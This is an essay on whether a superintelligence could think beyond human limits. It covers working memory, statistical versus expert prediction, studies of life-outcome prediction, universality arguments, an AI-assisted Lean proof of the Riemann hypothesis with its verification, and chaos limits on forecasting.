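A computer can combine thousands of measurements at once, while a person can combine only a few. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tried to find the human limit in *How many variables can humans process?* They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading statistical charts. Each participant had to complete sentences to correctly describe bar charts about made-up everyday matters, such as cake preferences.

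The variables in each chart interacted, meaning the effect of one depended on the others. A chart with two variables might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones. A third variable, such as icing, could change the difference between the two flavours, and a fourth could change the effect of the icing. Every variable had two values, so each extra one doubled the number of bars. To separate the difficulty of the relationship from the amount of reading, the researchers compared one four-variable chart with two three-variable charts, so there were 16 bars to read in both cases.

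Halford and colleagues found that accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and that people did no better than chance with five. One participant said, "I kept losing information," according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a Phys.org article. The researchers concluded that the limit is about four variables. *The Magical Mystery Four*, by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, similarly puts the central store of working memory at three to five meaningful items.

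The limit applies only to variables that someone has to consider together. A shopper can easily add up 100 prices by keeping one running total, because the price of milk doesn't depend on the price of bread.

People also get around the limit by chunking, or treating a familiar group of items as one. For an experienced baker, creaming butter, sugar and eggs together is a single step. Strong chess players can glance at a position from a real game and remember far more pieces than a novice can. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* describes the standard explanation that experts remember no more chunks than novices, but their chunks are larger. When the pieces are arranged at random, experts recognise few familiar groups and their large advantage disappears.

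Chunks are therefore least useful in unfamiliar situations. According to a 2005 news release from the University of Queensland, where Halford worked, a worker under time pressure may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, particularly when circumstances combine in an unusual way.

Writing extends the limit of four variables, since a person can work through a problem a few at a time and note each result. Software extends it much further. A statistics program can fit a formula with a hundred variables in a second, but the analyst using it still can't grasp how all hundred work together and may not notice when the formula is wrong.

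### When more variables make predictions worse

Extra variables introduce a source of error, for machines as well as people. Suppose a university wants to predict the first-year marks of applicants from many schools. It could use the average mark of all its past students for everyone, or a separate average for each school. The single average leaves out differences between schools, and statisticians call the resulting error bias. The separate averages include those differences, but each is based on fewer students, so a couple of unusually good or bad ones can distort it, which statisticians call variance.

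Say that the true averages of schools typically differ from the overall average by 3 points, and that students typically differ from the average of their own school by 10. The expected squared error is then about 10² + 3² = 109 with the single average. With separate averages, each based on *n* past students, it is

10² + 10²/*n*.

| Past students per school | Single average | Separate averages | Best mixture of the two |
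|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 109 | 125 | 106.6 |
| 25 | 109 | 104 | 102.8 |
| Unlimited | 109 | 100 | 100 |

With four students per school, the extra detail does more harm than good. Separate averages become the better choice only when there are more than about 11 students per school. The last column is for a university that weights each school's average according to how many students it is based on. This method always does at least as well as either simple method, so a reasoner that weighs evidence correctly never does worse for having another variable.

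A superintelligence may not gain much. Even unlimited data would reduce the error by only 8% here, because most of the error comes from differences between students at the same school. Adding more variables could explain some of those differences, but it also leaves less data for each combination of variables. Ten yes-or-no questions divide people into 1,024 groups, so a 4,000-person survey would average about four people per group.

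### Formulas and experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' informal judgement with statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, later combined many studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies. In the others, formulas had no substantial lead, but they are usually much cheaper than an expert.

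*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, but their ratings had almost no correlation with who later got into trouble. A formula that used three facts from the prisoner's record predicted this better, though still poorly.

Robyn Dawes also showed that a formula adding up a few relevant facts with equal weights often predicted outcomes better than experts did. Equal weights are bound to be slightly wrong, which adds bias, but nobody has to estimate them from a limited sample, so they add no variance. An expert's weights change from case to case, depending on how tired the expert is or which fact stands out.

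Experts can notice things that a short formula leaves out. In an example of Meehl's, a formula may rightly give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. People tend to make too many exceptions, for facts that matter much less than a broken leg. A machine that knew thousands of such facts, and how much each one usually matters, could make exceptions only when they were justified.

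Some kinds of expert perform well without help. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which the experts who perform well are weather forecasters, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts, and judges of livestock, soil and grain. Those who perform badly are clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, counsellors, court judges, parole officers, people who select students or staff, lie detector examiners, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers, behavioural researchers and astrologers.

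Shanteau thought feedback explained much of the difference. Weather forecasters face the same task every day, apply the same criteria and soon find out whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years for the result, and never learns how the prisoners who were not released would have behaved.

Most of the professions in which experts perform poorly also have to judge or predict human behaviour, so another possible explanation is that the facts available to them don't settle the answer. A machine trained on thousands of past cases would get the feedback that parole officers lack. If it still predicted badly, this explanation would look more likely.

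### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 was a test of this kind. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The variables came from tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. The teams saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home.

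The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had lost a job. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

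A model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so combining them improved accuracy only slightly.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They chose many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. They attribute the failures partly to irreducible error and partly to what they call learning error, the failure to find the best prediction that the data allow.

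The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but after the age of nine her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. A boy, Charles, did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. The model had predicted an average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. Another girl, Hennessey, said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

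Learning error came from having too many variables and too few families. Suppose an expert reduced the variables to 1,000 and allowed any two of them to interact. A model would then have to estimate 1,000 single effects and 499,500 interactions from only 2,121 families. A superintelligence with a good theory of child development could rule out most of these effects and interactions in advance, though Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such a theory now. Collecting more variables could reduce the other kind of error by revealing a helpful neighbour or a violent home, but it would increase learning error by making the useful patterns harder to find.

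*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to particular information. This matters for a superintelligence because it might collect information that the survey didn't. Nobody could have predicted Charles's bad term from data collected when he was nine, but his mother could see the problem once she knew what was happening in the basement.

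The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, choosing from over 15,000 variables. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Height at 15 was one of the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but sex and height at nine were enough to match that score.

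These standard models each selected at most 50 variables, so they were a weak test of whether thousands of small influences add up. Cantrell and colleagues also note that newer methods might do better.

In a stronger test, reported in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18–45 would have a child in the next three years. The researchers trained some models on a detailed survey of about a thousand people and others on government records of four million. Each model received an F1 score, which combines the share of its predicted births that happened with the share of actual births it predicted. A perfect model scores 1.

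| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Survey: age, education and a few other basic facts | 0.25 |
| Survey: stated plans to have children | 0.64 |
| Survey: best model | 0.76 |
| Government records: best model | 0.59 |

Most of the survey model's accuracy came from asking people about their plans for children. The records cover income, housing, relatives and much else over 25 years, but not what people intend. Part of the survey model's lead over the records model came from births being more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63–0.68, still at least as high as the records model, which had thousands of times as much data.

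Two methods designed to find subtle patterns in the records, a language model and a version of life2vec, did no better than ordinary ones. Life2vec treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that life2vec, trained on the records of six million Danes, extracted information about mortality from the sequences. For Dutch births, the language model and the version of life2vec both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a standard method.

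Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurate predictions could get, which researchers can rarely do for life outcomes. They simulated people whose plans never changed and left only the biology of conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure to chance. A perfect model of the survey data would then score 0.86–0.94. The best real model found 66% of the people who had a child, so there seems to be room for improvement, but the true limit is probably lower than the simulation suggests because people also change their minds and separate. More of the same data would help little, since the gains from extra records became marginal after about 100,000 people. Health records, which the researchers did not have, might help more.

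### Patterns too diffuse for a person to state

Weighing thousands of variables helps greatly when each adds a little separate information. For example, a yes-or-no question might have 1,001 independent clues, each of which points to the right answer 52% of the time. A person who followed the majority of three clues would be right 53% of the time, while one who followed the majority of all 1,001 would be right about 90% of the time.

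Finding such clues takes a lot of data. In a sample of 2,121 cases, the size of the training set in the Fragile Families Challenge, more than 300 out of 10,000 useless clues would be right at least 52% of the time by luck, while in a sample of two million, none would. The survey's questions also overlap heavily, so their answers are far from independent.

Genetics is a more promising subject because it has far more data. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence. A person reading ten letters a second would need almost 30,000 years to read them all. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to a sequence with and without the change. A large drop suggests that evolution has tended to weed out such changes. Arc reports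 that the model was over 90% accurate in telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. AI weather models similarly learn patterns from decades of records instead of relying on equations written by people.

People can describe some of what such a model learns. Researchers who examined the inside of Evo 2 found that it had learned features biologists already knew, such as gene boundaries and elements of protein structure. People can state many of these patterns one at a time, but they could not combine them all to judge a new mutation.

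Noah Smith conjectures that much of the world follows "cloud laws" of this kind. He argues that large teams of people with computers can't fully make up for each person's limits. Someone has to notice a pattern and then simplify it enough to explain it to others, whereas a machine can use the pattern as it is.

One reader of Smith's essay objected that engineers already control many systems without knowing their laws. A thermostat works without a theory of how heat moves through a house, because it only has to respond when the room gets too cold. The reader added that AI's benefits in controlling fusion reactors seem marginal so far. Smith replied that simple feedback rules never produced natural language. That is a good answer for language, but it doesn't show how many other problems are similar.

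Language also provides an unusually large amount of data. Models learn it from trillions of words, while 80 years of quarterly economic figures provide 320 observations of each variable, and the economy changed over that period. If economies do follow cloud laws, there may be too little data to learn them. The Dutch births are a discouraging example because data was plentiful, yet the methods best suited to finding diffuse patterns found nothing that simpler ones had missed.

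A pattern that predicts well may also be useless for changing anything. A falling barometer predicts rain, but nobody can prevent rain by holding the needle still. To use a cloud law to change outcomes, a machine would have to predict the effects of an intervention, which it can seldom learn to do from passive records alone. This is less of an obstacle in a factory than in a national economy, because in a factory the machine can try small changes and measure the results.

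### Connections between subjects

Breadth of knowledge is a separate advantage. An important connection may involve only two or three facts, few enough for anyone to consider together, and still go unnoticed because no one person knows them all. If medicine had 500 specialities, there would be 124,750 pairs of them, and few people closely follow the research in even one pair.

The information scientist Don Swanson found a connection of this kind in 1986. One group of articles reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets less likely to clump and reduces the tightening of blood vessels. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and blood vessels that tighten too readily. The two groups of articles hardly ever cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor,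 combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that it delayed attacks in the cold, though only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

A computer can easily search for more chains like this, in which a substance changes something in the body that contributes to a disease, but there are far too many of them. If a substance affects 100 things in the body, and each of those plays a part in 50 diseases, there are 5,000 chains to consider. Most make no real difference to the disease, because the effect is too small or the substance has another effect that cancels it out. Broad knowledge is enough to list the chains, but picking the promising ones takes judgement, and confirming them takes experiments.

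Modern AI has had some success at choosing among many options. In 2025, David Fajgenbaum of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues reported on a patient with a severe form of Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system damages the body's own organs. An AI tool had ranked adalimumab, a common arthritis drug, first among about 4,000 existing drugs as a possible treatment. The patient took it after other treatments had failed and was still in remission almost two years later. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a single patient how often the drug would work.

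Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several cooperating AI agents, worked on a problem in microbiology the same year. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. The DNA can attach itself to tails from several kinds of virus, each of which infects different bacteria. The system ranked this explanation first within two days of receiving the question. The team's experiments, which had taken years, had already confirmed it. However, the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, which made the connection easier to find.

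In 2025, Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, identified the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Laboratory tests supported the idea: the drug helped cells from the retina clear away debris. Clinical trials would be needed to show whether it preserves sight.

Existing drugs are well suited to this kind of search because doctors already know a lot about their safety and can skip some early tests. But successful cases don't show how many suggestions failed. A laboratory can test every suggestion if one in five works, but if only one in 500 does, a machine that produces thousands of plausible connections will mostly give laboratories wrong ones to test, unless it also gets better at telling which are worth testing.

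## Whether some thoughts are beyond any human

Greater speed, more copies, more memory and broader knowledge would give a superintelligence more of what people already have. A quality superintelligence might also have thoughts that no person could ever have, just as no chimpanzee can follow a geometry proof. Some people doubt that such thoughts exist.

### The universality argument

Their main argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads a symbol on a tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves along. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. He also proved that a single machine of this kind can be universal, meaning that it can do the work of any other machine if it has a description of that machine. From this, the argument goes as follows:

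1. Everything a digital computer does consists of simple steps like those of Turing's machine.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any such step.
3. The thoughts of a superintelligence running on a computer consist of these steps.
4. A person could therefore work through any thought the superintelligence has, given enough time.

The argument depends only on the machine's thoughts being computations, which they are, because everything a digital computer does is computation. It holds whether or not human thought is also computation, which people dispute. In a note to his 2014 book, Bostrom accepts that people can in principle solve every computable problem this way, though very slowly.

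Even if so, a quality superintelligence could differ from a very fast one by using better methods. Suppose two clerks have to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. The first reads from the top and may need a million steps. The second keeps halving the list, as the laboratory did with its 16 genes, and needs at most 20. To keep up, the first clerk would have to work 50,000 times as fast, or 33 million times as fast if the list had a billion names. No fixed increase in speed would be enough for lists of every length. Still, the first clerk could learn the better method in a minute, so a mind can be better in quality without having any thought that others can't share.

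### Carrying out a thought without having it

A machine's thought could be too long for any one person to work through in practice, even if a person could follow it in principle. If a computer performs 10¹⁵ steps a second for an hour, a person who performs one step a second would need 114 billion years to repeat them, about eight times the age of the universe. All eight billion people alive, sharing the work perfectly, would still need 14 years.

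People also make mistakes. A member of a reading group on Bostrom's book, who had once acted out a Turing machine in a class, thought even a massive team would struggle. Repeating each step can fix this. Suppose a person gets one step in 1,000 wrong and has a million steps to do. If they do each step once, the result will almost certainly be wrong. If they do each step five times and take the majority answer, there is about a 99% chance that all million are right, provided the mistakes are independent. This takes five times as long, but the argument allows unlimited time.

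A more serious problem is that a person can carry out steps without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment in which a man in a room uses a rule book to write sensible replies to questions in Chinese, without understanding a word of the language. Similarly, somebody who worked through a superintelligence's proof one symbol at a time would see only a very long series of noughts and ones. Many philosophers answer Searle by saying that the man, the book and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, this doesn't help the universality argument, because the person working through the proof still wouldn't understand it.

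A person must also know which steps to carry out. Another member of the reading group imagined giving a monkey a very fast universal computer. The monkey might want unlimited bananas, but it would not know how to use the computer to get them. People are better off than the monkey, but they face the same difficulty whenever nobody knows a method for solving a problem. They could try every possible program, but there are about 10³⁰ programs just 100 bits long, and trying them all only helps if they can recognise the right answer.

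### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch applies the argument to understanding instead of following steps. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. He compares this to number systems. Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but ten digits and place value are enough to write a number of any size, so there is no further jump for a number system to make. Like Chollet, Deutsch expects tools to help people make up for a machine's extra speed and memory. He thinks that declaring part of the world beyond human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

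This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that some things have no explanation. But something could have an explanation too long for a person to take in. For example, the logician Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write a short mathematical statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and the axioms of mathematics would imply a falsehood. So if the axioms are reliable, the statement is true, and its shortest proof has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

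The example also supports Deutsch's claim, because a person who assumes the axioms are reliable can see in a minute why the statement is true. A truth with an enormous proof from one set of axioms can still have a short explanation that uses assumptions from outside them. Nobody knows whether every important truth has an explanation short enough for a person. Deutsch's claim is an unproven conjecture, unlike Turing's result about machines.

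### Differences of degree and of kind

DragonGod started a long exchange on the forum LessWrong by defending a similar view. DragonGod suspects that the median person's abilities are closer to those of the best possible mind of limited size than to those of a honeybee. On this account, brains became universal learners somewhere between bees and people, and a superintelligence would differ from us only in degree.

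Ants are an obvious difficulty. Nerve cells can do the work of the simple circuits that make up a computer, so an ant's nervous system may also be universal apart from its tiny memory. Yet nobody can teach an ant arithmetic. DragonGod answers that an ant may have universal hardware but lack the software of a universal learner, which people have. But this answer can no longer rely on Turing's proof, which is about machines that follow rules, not what they can learn. One person pointed out in reply that nobody has proved that universal learners exist. Another asked at what IQ a person becomes one, since some people never understand decimal points however long they study. If there is no sharp line, a machine could be more of a universal learner than the cleverest person.

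Several people replied that a large enough difference in quantity matters as much as a difference in kind. One gave the example of cutting a reasoner's error rate per step from 5% to 0.000001%. The reasoner could then complete a million-step plan 99% of the time, even if a single error would ruin it. Every step might be within a person's understanding, but no person could produce the plan unaided. Another reply gave the example of a medieval lord who has no idea what someone who knows how to make gunpowder is about to do, even though their brains are alike.

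Another reply, based on evolution, is that people are nowhere near the limit of intelligence. On this view, our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon as any of them were clever enough, so we are probably about as stupid as a species can be and still build one. This is a good reason not to assume that evolution stopped near that limit, but the timing is doubtful. People anatomically like us have existed for some 300,000 years and built cities only in the last several thousand, so something besides intelligence, perhaps climate or a lack of accumulated knowledge, must also have held them back.

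By the end of the discussion, DragonGod accepted that a machine able to think about many things at once might have a huge advantage and could solve in a reasonable time what would take people centuries, but still doubted that it could solve anything people never would. Another participant thought that whether it could had no practical importance. That seems right for a company or an army competing with a superintelligence, since a solution that arrives centuries late is useless. The question matters more to people who hope to learn from the machine. If it is only quicker, it can teach them what it has found, but if they can't understand some of its concepts, it can only tell them the results.

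### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some thoughts are beyond any human. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. A monkey, for instance, can't form the concept of an electron, and more lessons won't change this. Human brains are also products of evolution, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can grasp everything.

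McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about nerve cells through our senses and instruments, but neither method lets us observe both. He argues that studying either one only leads us to more concepts of the same sort, so we can't reach the concept that connects them. He doesn't think the connection is magical, and a mind built differently might even find it obvious. A superintelligence of that kind could know the answer but be unable to explain it to us.

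One objection to McGinn's argument is that people have formed many concepts that didn't come from their senses or introspection. Nobody can see or picture a curved four-dimensional space, but physicists understand it well enough through mathematics to correct satellite clocks. McGinn would have to show that people couldn't understand consciousness in some similarly indirect way. Past failures aren't enough to show this, because people have often solved problems after centuries of failed attempts.

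The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to the comparison with monkeys. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he points out that a monkey isn't puzzled about electrons, because it can understand neither the question nor the answer. People do understand questions about consciousness, at least well enough to be puzzled. Dennett asks for a clear case of a creature that is baffled by a question but unable to understand the true answer. This is a fair demand, but it can't rule out closure, because if there are questions that people can't even ask, nobody will be able to give an example of one.

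### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Since November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis has had a proof that people don't yet understand, although they understand the question. The hypothesis, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread out, takes a few lines to state, but the proof, by Levent Alpöge and Claude, was at first 17 million lines long.

Alpöge worked on it with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he describes the argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had found a new proof of a related result about how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. His method is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero *m* times at each of *N* solutions, then

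*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

The larger *m* is, the tighter the limit on the number of solutions.

A counterpart to *m* is hard to find for ordinary whole numbers, and Alpöge compares the difficulty to that of differentiating a whole number. The proof uses chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift has an effect like raising *m* by one. A longer chain gives a stronger result, but its drawbacks eventually grow faster than its benefits. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, which is a million for primes up to a trillion.

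By his own account, Alpöge combined two ideas from a simpler problem and steered Claude to the right setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the result before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Yet he said of Claude's √*X* suggestion, "what else could it be?" He might never have thought of it, but it seemed obvious to him once Claude had proposed it, so the thought was not closed to him.

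Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

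On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version with about 76,000 lines. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need eight years to read the original and under two weeks to read the short version. Following the mathematics would take far longer in both cases, but a person can at least read the short version.

### Checking the proof

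Mathematicians were sure that the proof was correct within a day, although none of them had read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of mathematics, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. The communities then had to confirm three further points:

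- The 17 million lines compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement and not something similar but easier. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, agreed that this was so.

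A faulty checker could accept a faulty proof, but two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that another checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. The short version also passed its checks.

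This is a very favourable case for people supervising a machine they can't follow. They only had to understand the short statement being proved and trust a few programs that are tiny compared with the proof. No program could check a superintelligence's 60,000-page case for a tax reform in the same way.

### Using the result and understanding it

People can also use the theorem without understanding its proof. For decades, mathematicians have published results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and these are now theorems. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by less than

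√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

whenever *x* is at least 2,657. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, far too many to count, but the formula is now certain to give that number to within 4 × 10²⁰. Its first 17 or so digits are therefore correct. An engineer who needs the figure can rely on it without having heard of a theta lift.

Mathematicians who understood the proof could, for example, say which parts of the argument are essential or judge whether it would work on a different problem. They are still far from this. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

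Two attempts to explain it show how far people have got. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims, but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but omits the proof of an arithmetic bound it needs. A specialist can follow the overall route in both, but the hardest parts are still only in the Lean code.

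The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that something people can't understand doesn't deserve to be called a proof. They want a proof to be intelligible, shareable, and a source of insight. Mathematicians do hope for these qualities, but their absence is no reason to doubt the theorem. The same standard would also call some human proofs into question. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages by many people, and few if any of them have understood every part.

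Producing a proof used to be good evidence that somebody understood a problem, so mathematicians gave credit for proofs. That evidence is no longer reliable now that machines can produce proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving similar credit for new explanations that make clear where the ideas come from.

Past proofs suggest that such explanations often arrive later. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. The Riemann proof has already shrunk by a factor of more than 200, and Alpöge expects it to become much simpler. But it may have a part that nobody can shorten, and the statement based on Gödel's methods shows that a short theorem need not have a short proof.

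The proof is so far better evidence for breadth and sustained effort than for a new kind of thought. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess, though he isn't a mathematician and the comparison leaves out the ideas Alpöge brought from the simpler problem. A number theorist who looked at an AI-written breakdown of the proof thought the proof drew on basically everything his field had produced in the last 50 years. No one person knows all of that work, though each part has people who know it.

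If specialists studied the proof for decades, with machines answering all their questions, and still couldn't apply its ideas to a new problem, that would be real evidence of cognitive closure. By early December 2026, they had been studying it for only about two weeks. Alessandro Maria Masullo has been writing a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI, which may also show whether the theorem was within human reach. He says it is far from ready and still has many problems.

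## Limits on prediction from chaos and missing information

Predicting a physical event, unlike proving a theorem, depends on measurements, which are never exact. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. Chaos is the main reason to doubt that any real mind could come close to this, because in a chaotic system tiny errors about the present soon become large errors about the future.

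Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos makes many predictions too hard even for a superintelligence, leaving it little room to outperform people on them.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out such a limit for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle, with gaps of length *L* between them. The ball rolls without friction, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. To find out how far ahead anyone can predict its path, Heninger compares two paths that start parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart:

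1. The ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance *b*. It hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with *b* = *R* sin θ.
2. On the other path, *b* differs by *d*, so the ball meets a slightly different tilt. The difference in tilt is *d* ÷ (*R* cos θ), which is at least *d*/*R* because cos θ is never more than 1.
3. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so any difference in tilt counts twice. The two paths therefore leave the disk at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other.
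4. The ball travels at least *L* before it reaches the next disk, and by then the paths are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*. With *L* = 5 cm and *R* = 2 cm, it grows at least fivefold. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the centre of a disk, the other misses it altogether.

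Better instruments help surprisingly little:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 12 |

Making the measurement a thousand times as precise lets us predict only four or five more bounces. The precision needed grows exponentially with the number of bounces we want to predict.

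Heninger puts the final limit on precision at the width of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Under this principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. But an atom's width is too strict a limit for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle alone would allow a position more than ten million times as precise, though the vibration of the atoms in the disks would probably limit precision before that. Even with ten million times the precision, the number of predictable bounces would rise only from 12 to about 22.

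The calculation is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass. The difficulty is that we don't know exactly where the ball starts, and thinking faster, thinking longer or running more copies can't supply that information. People can sometimes find a missing fact, for instance with a new blood test, but the outcome of a chaotic system eventually depends on details too small for anyone to measure. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence could still do better than people over eight bounces by designing sharper cameras or more exact parts.

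### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a good test of how firm such limits are, because forecasters have checked their predictions every day for decades. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the conventional two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, so they would grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Researchers extrapolated from this that nobody could usefully predict a particular day's weather more than two weeks ahead.

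Later research has changed the estimated limit only modestly. One group calculated in 2019 that cutting the initial error to a tenth of today's would make forecasts for the middle latitudes useful for about 15 days. In experiments with more detailed models, the limit was 17 days there and more than 20 days in the tropics.

As in pinball, each extra day of a weather forecast is harder to add than the last. Suppose forecasters can halve their starting error by halving the distance between their instruments in all three dimensions, which takes eight times as many instruments. If errors double every two days, this adds two days to the forecast. Adding four days would take 64 times as many instruments, and adding six would take 512 times.

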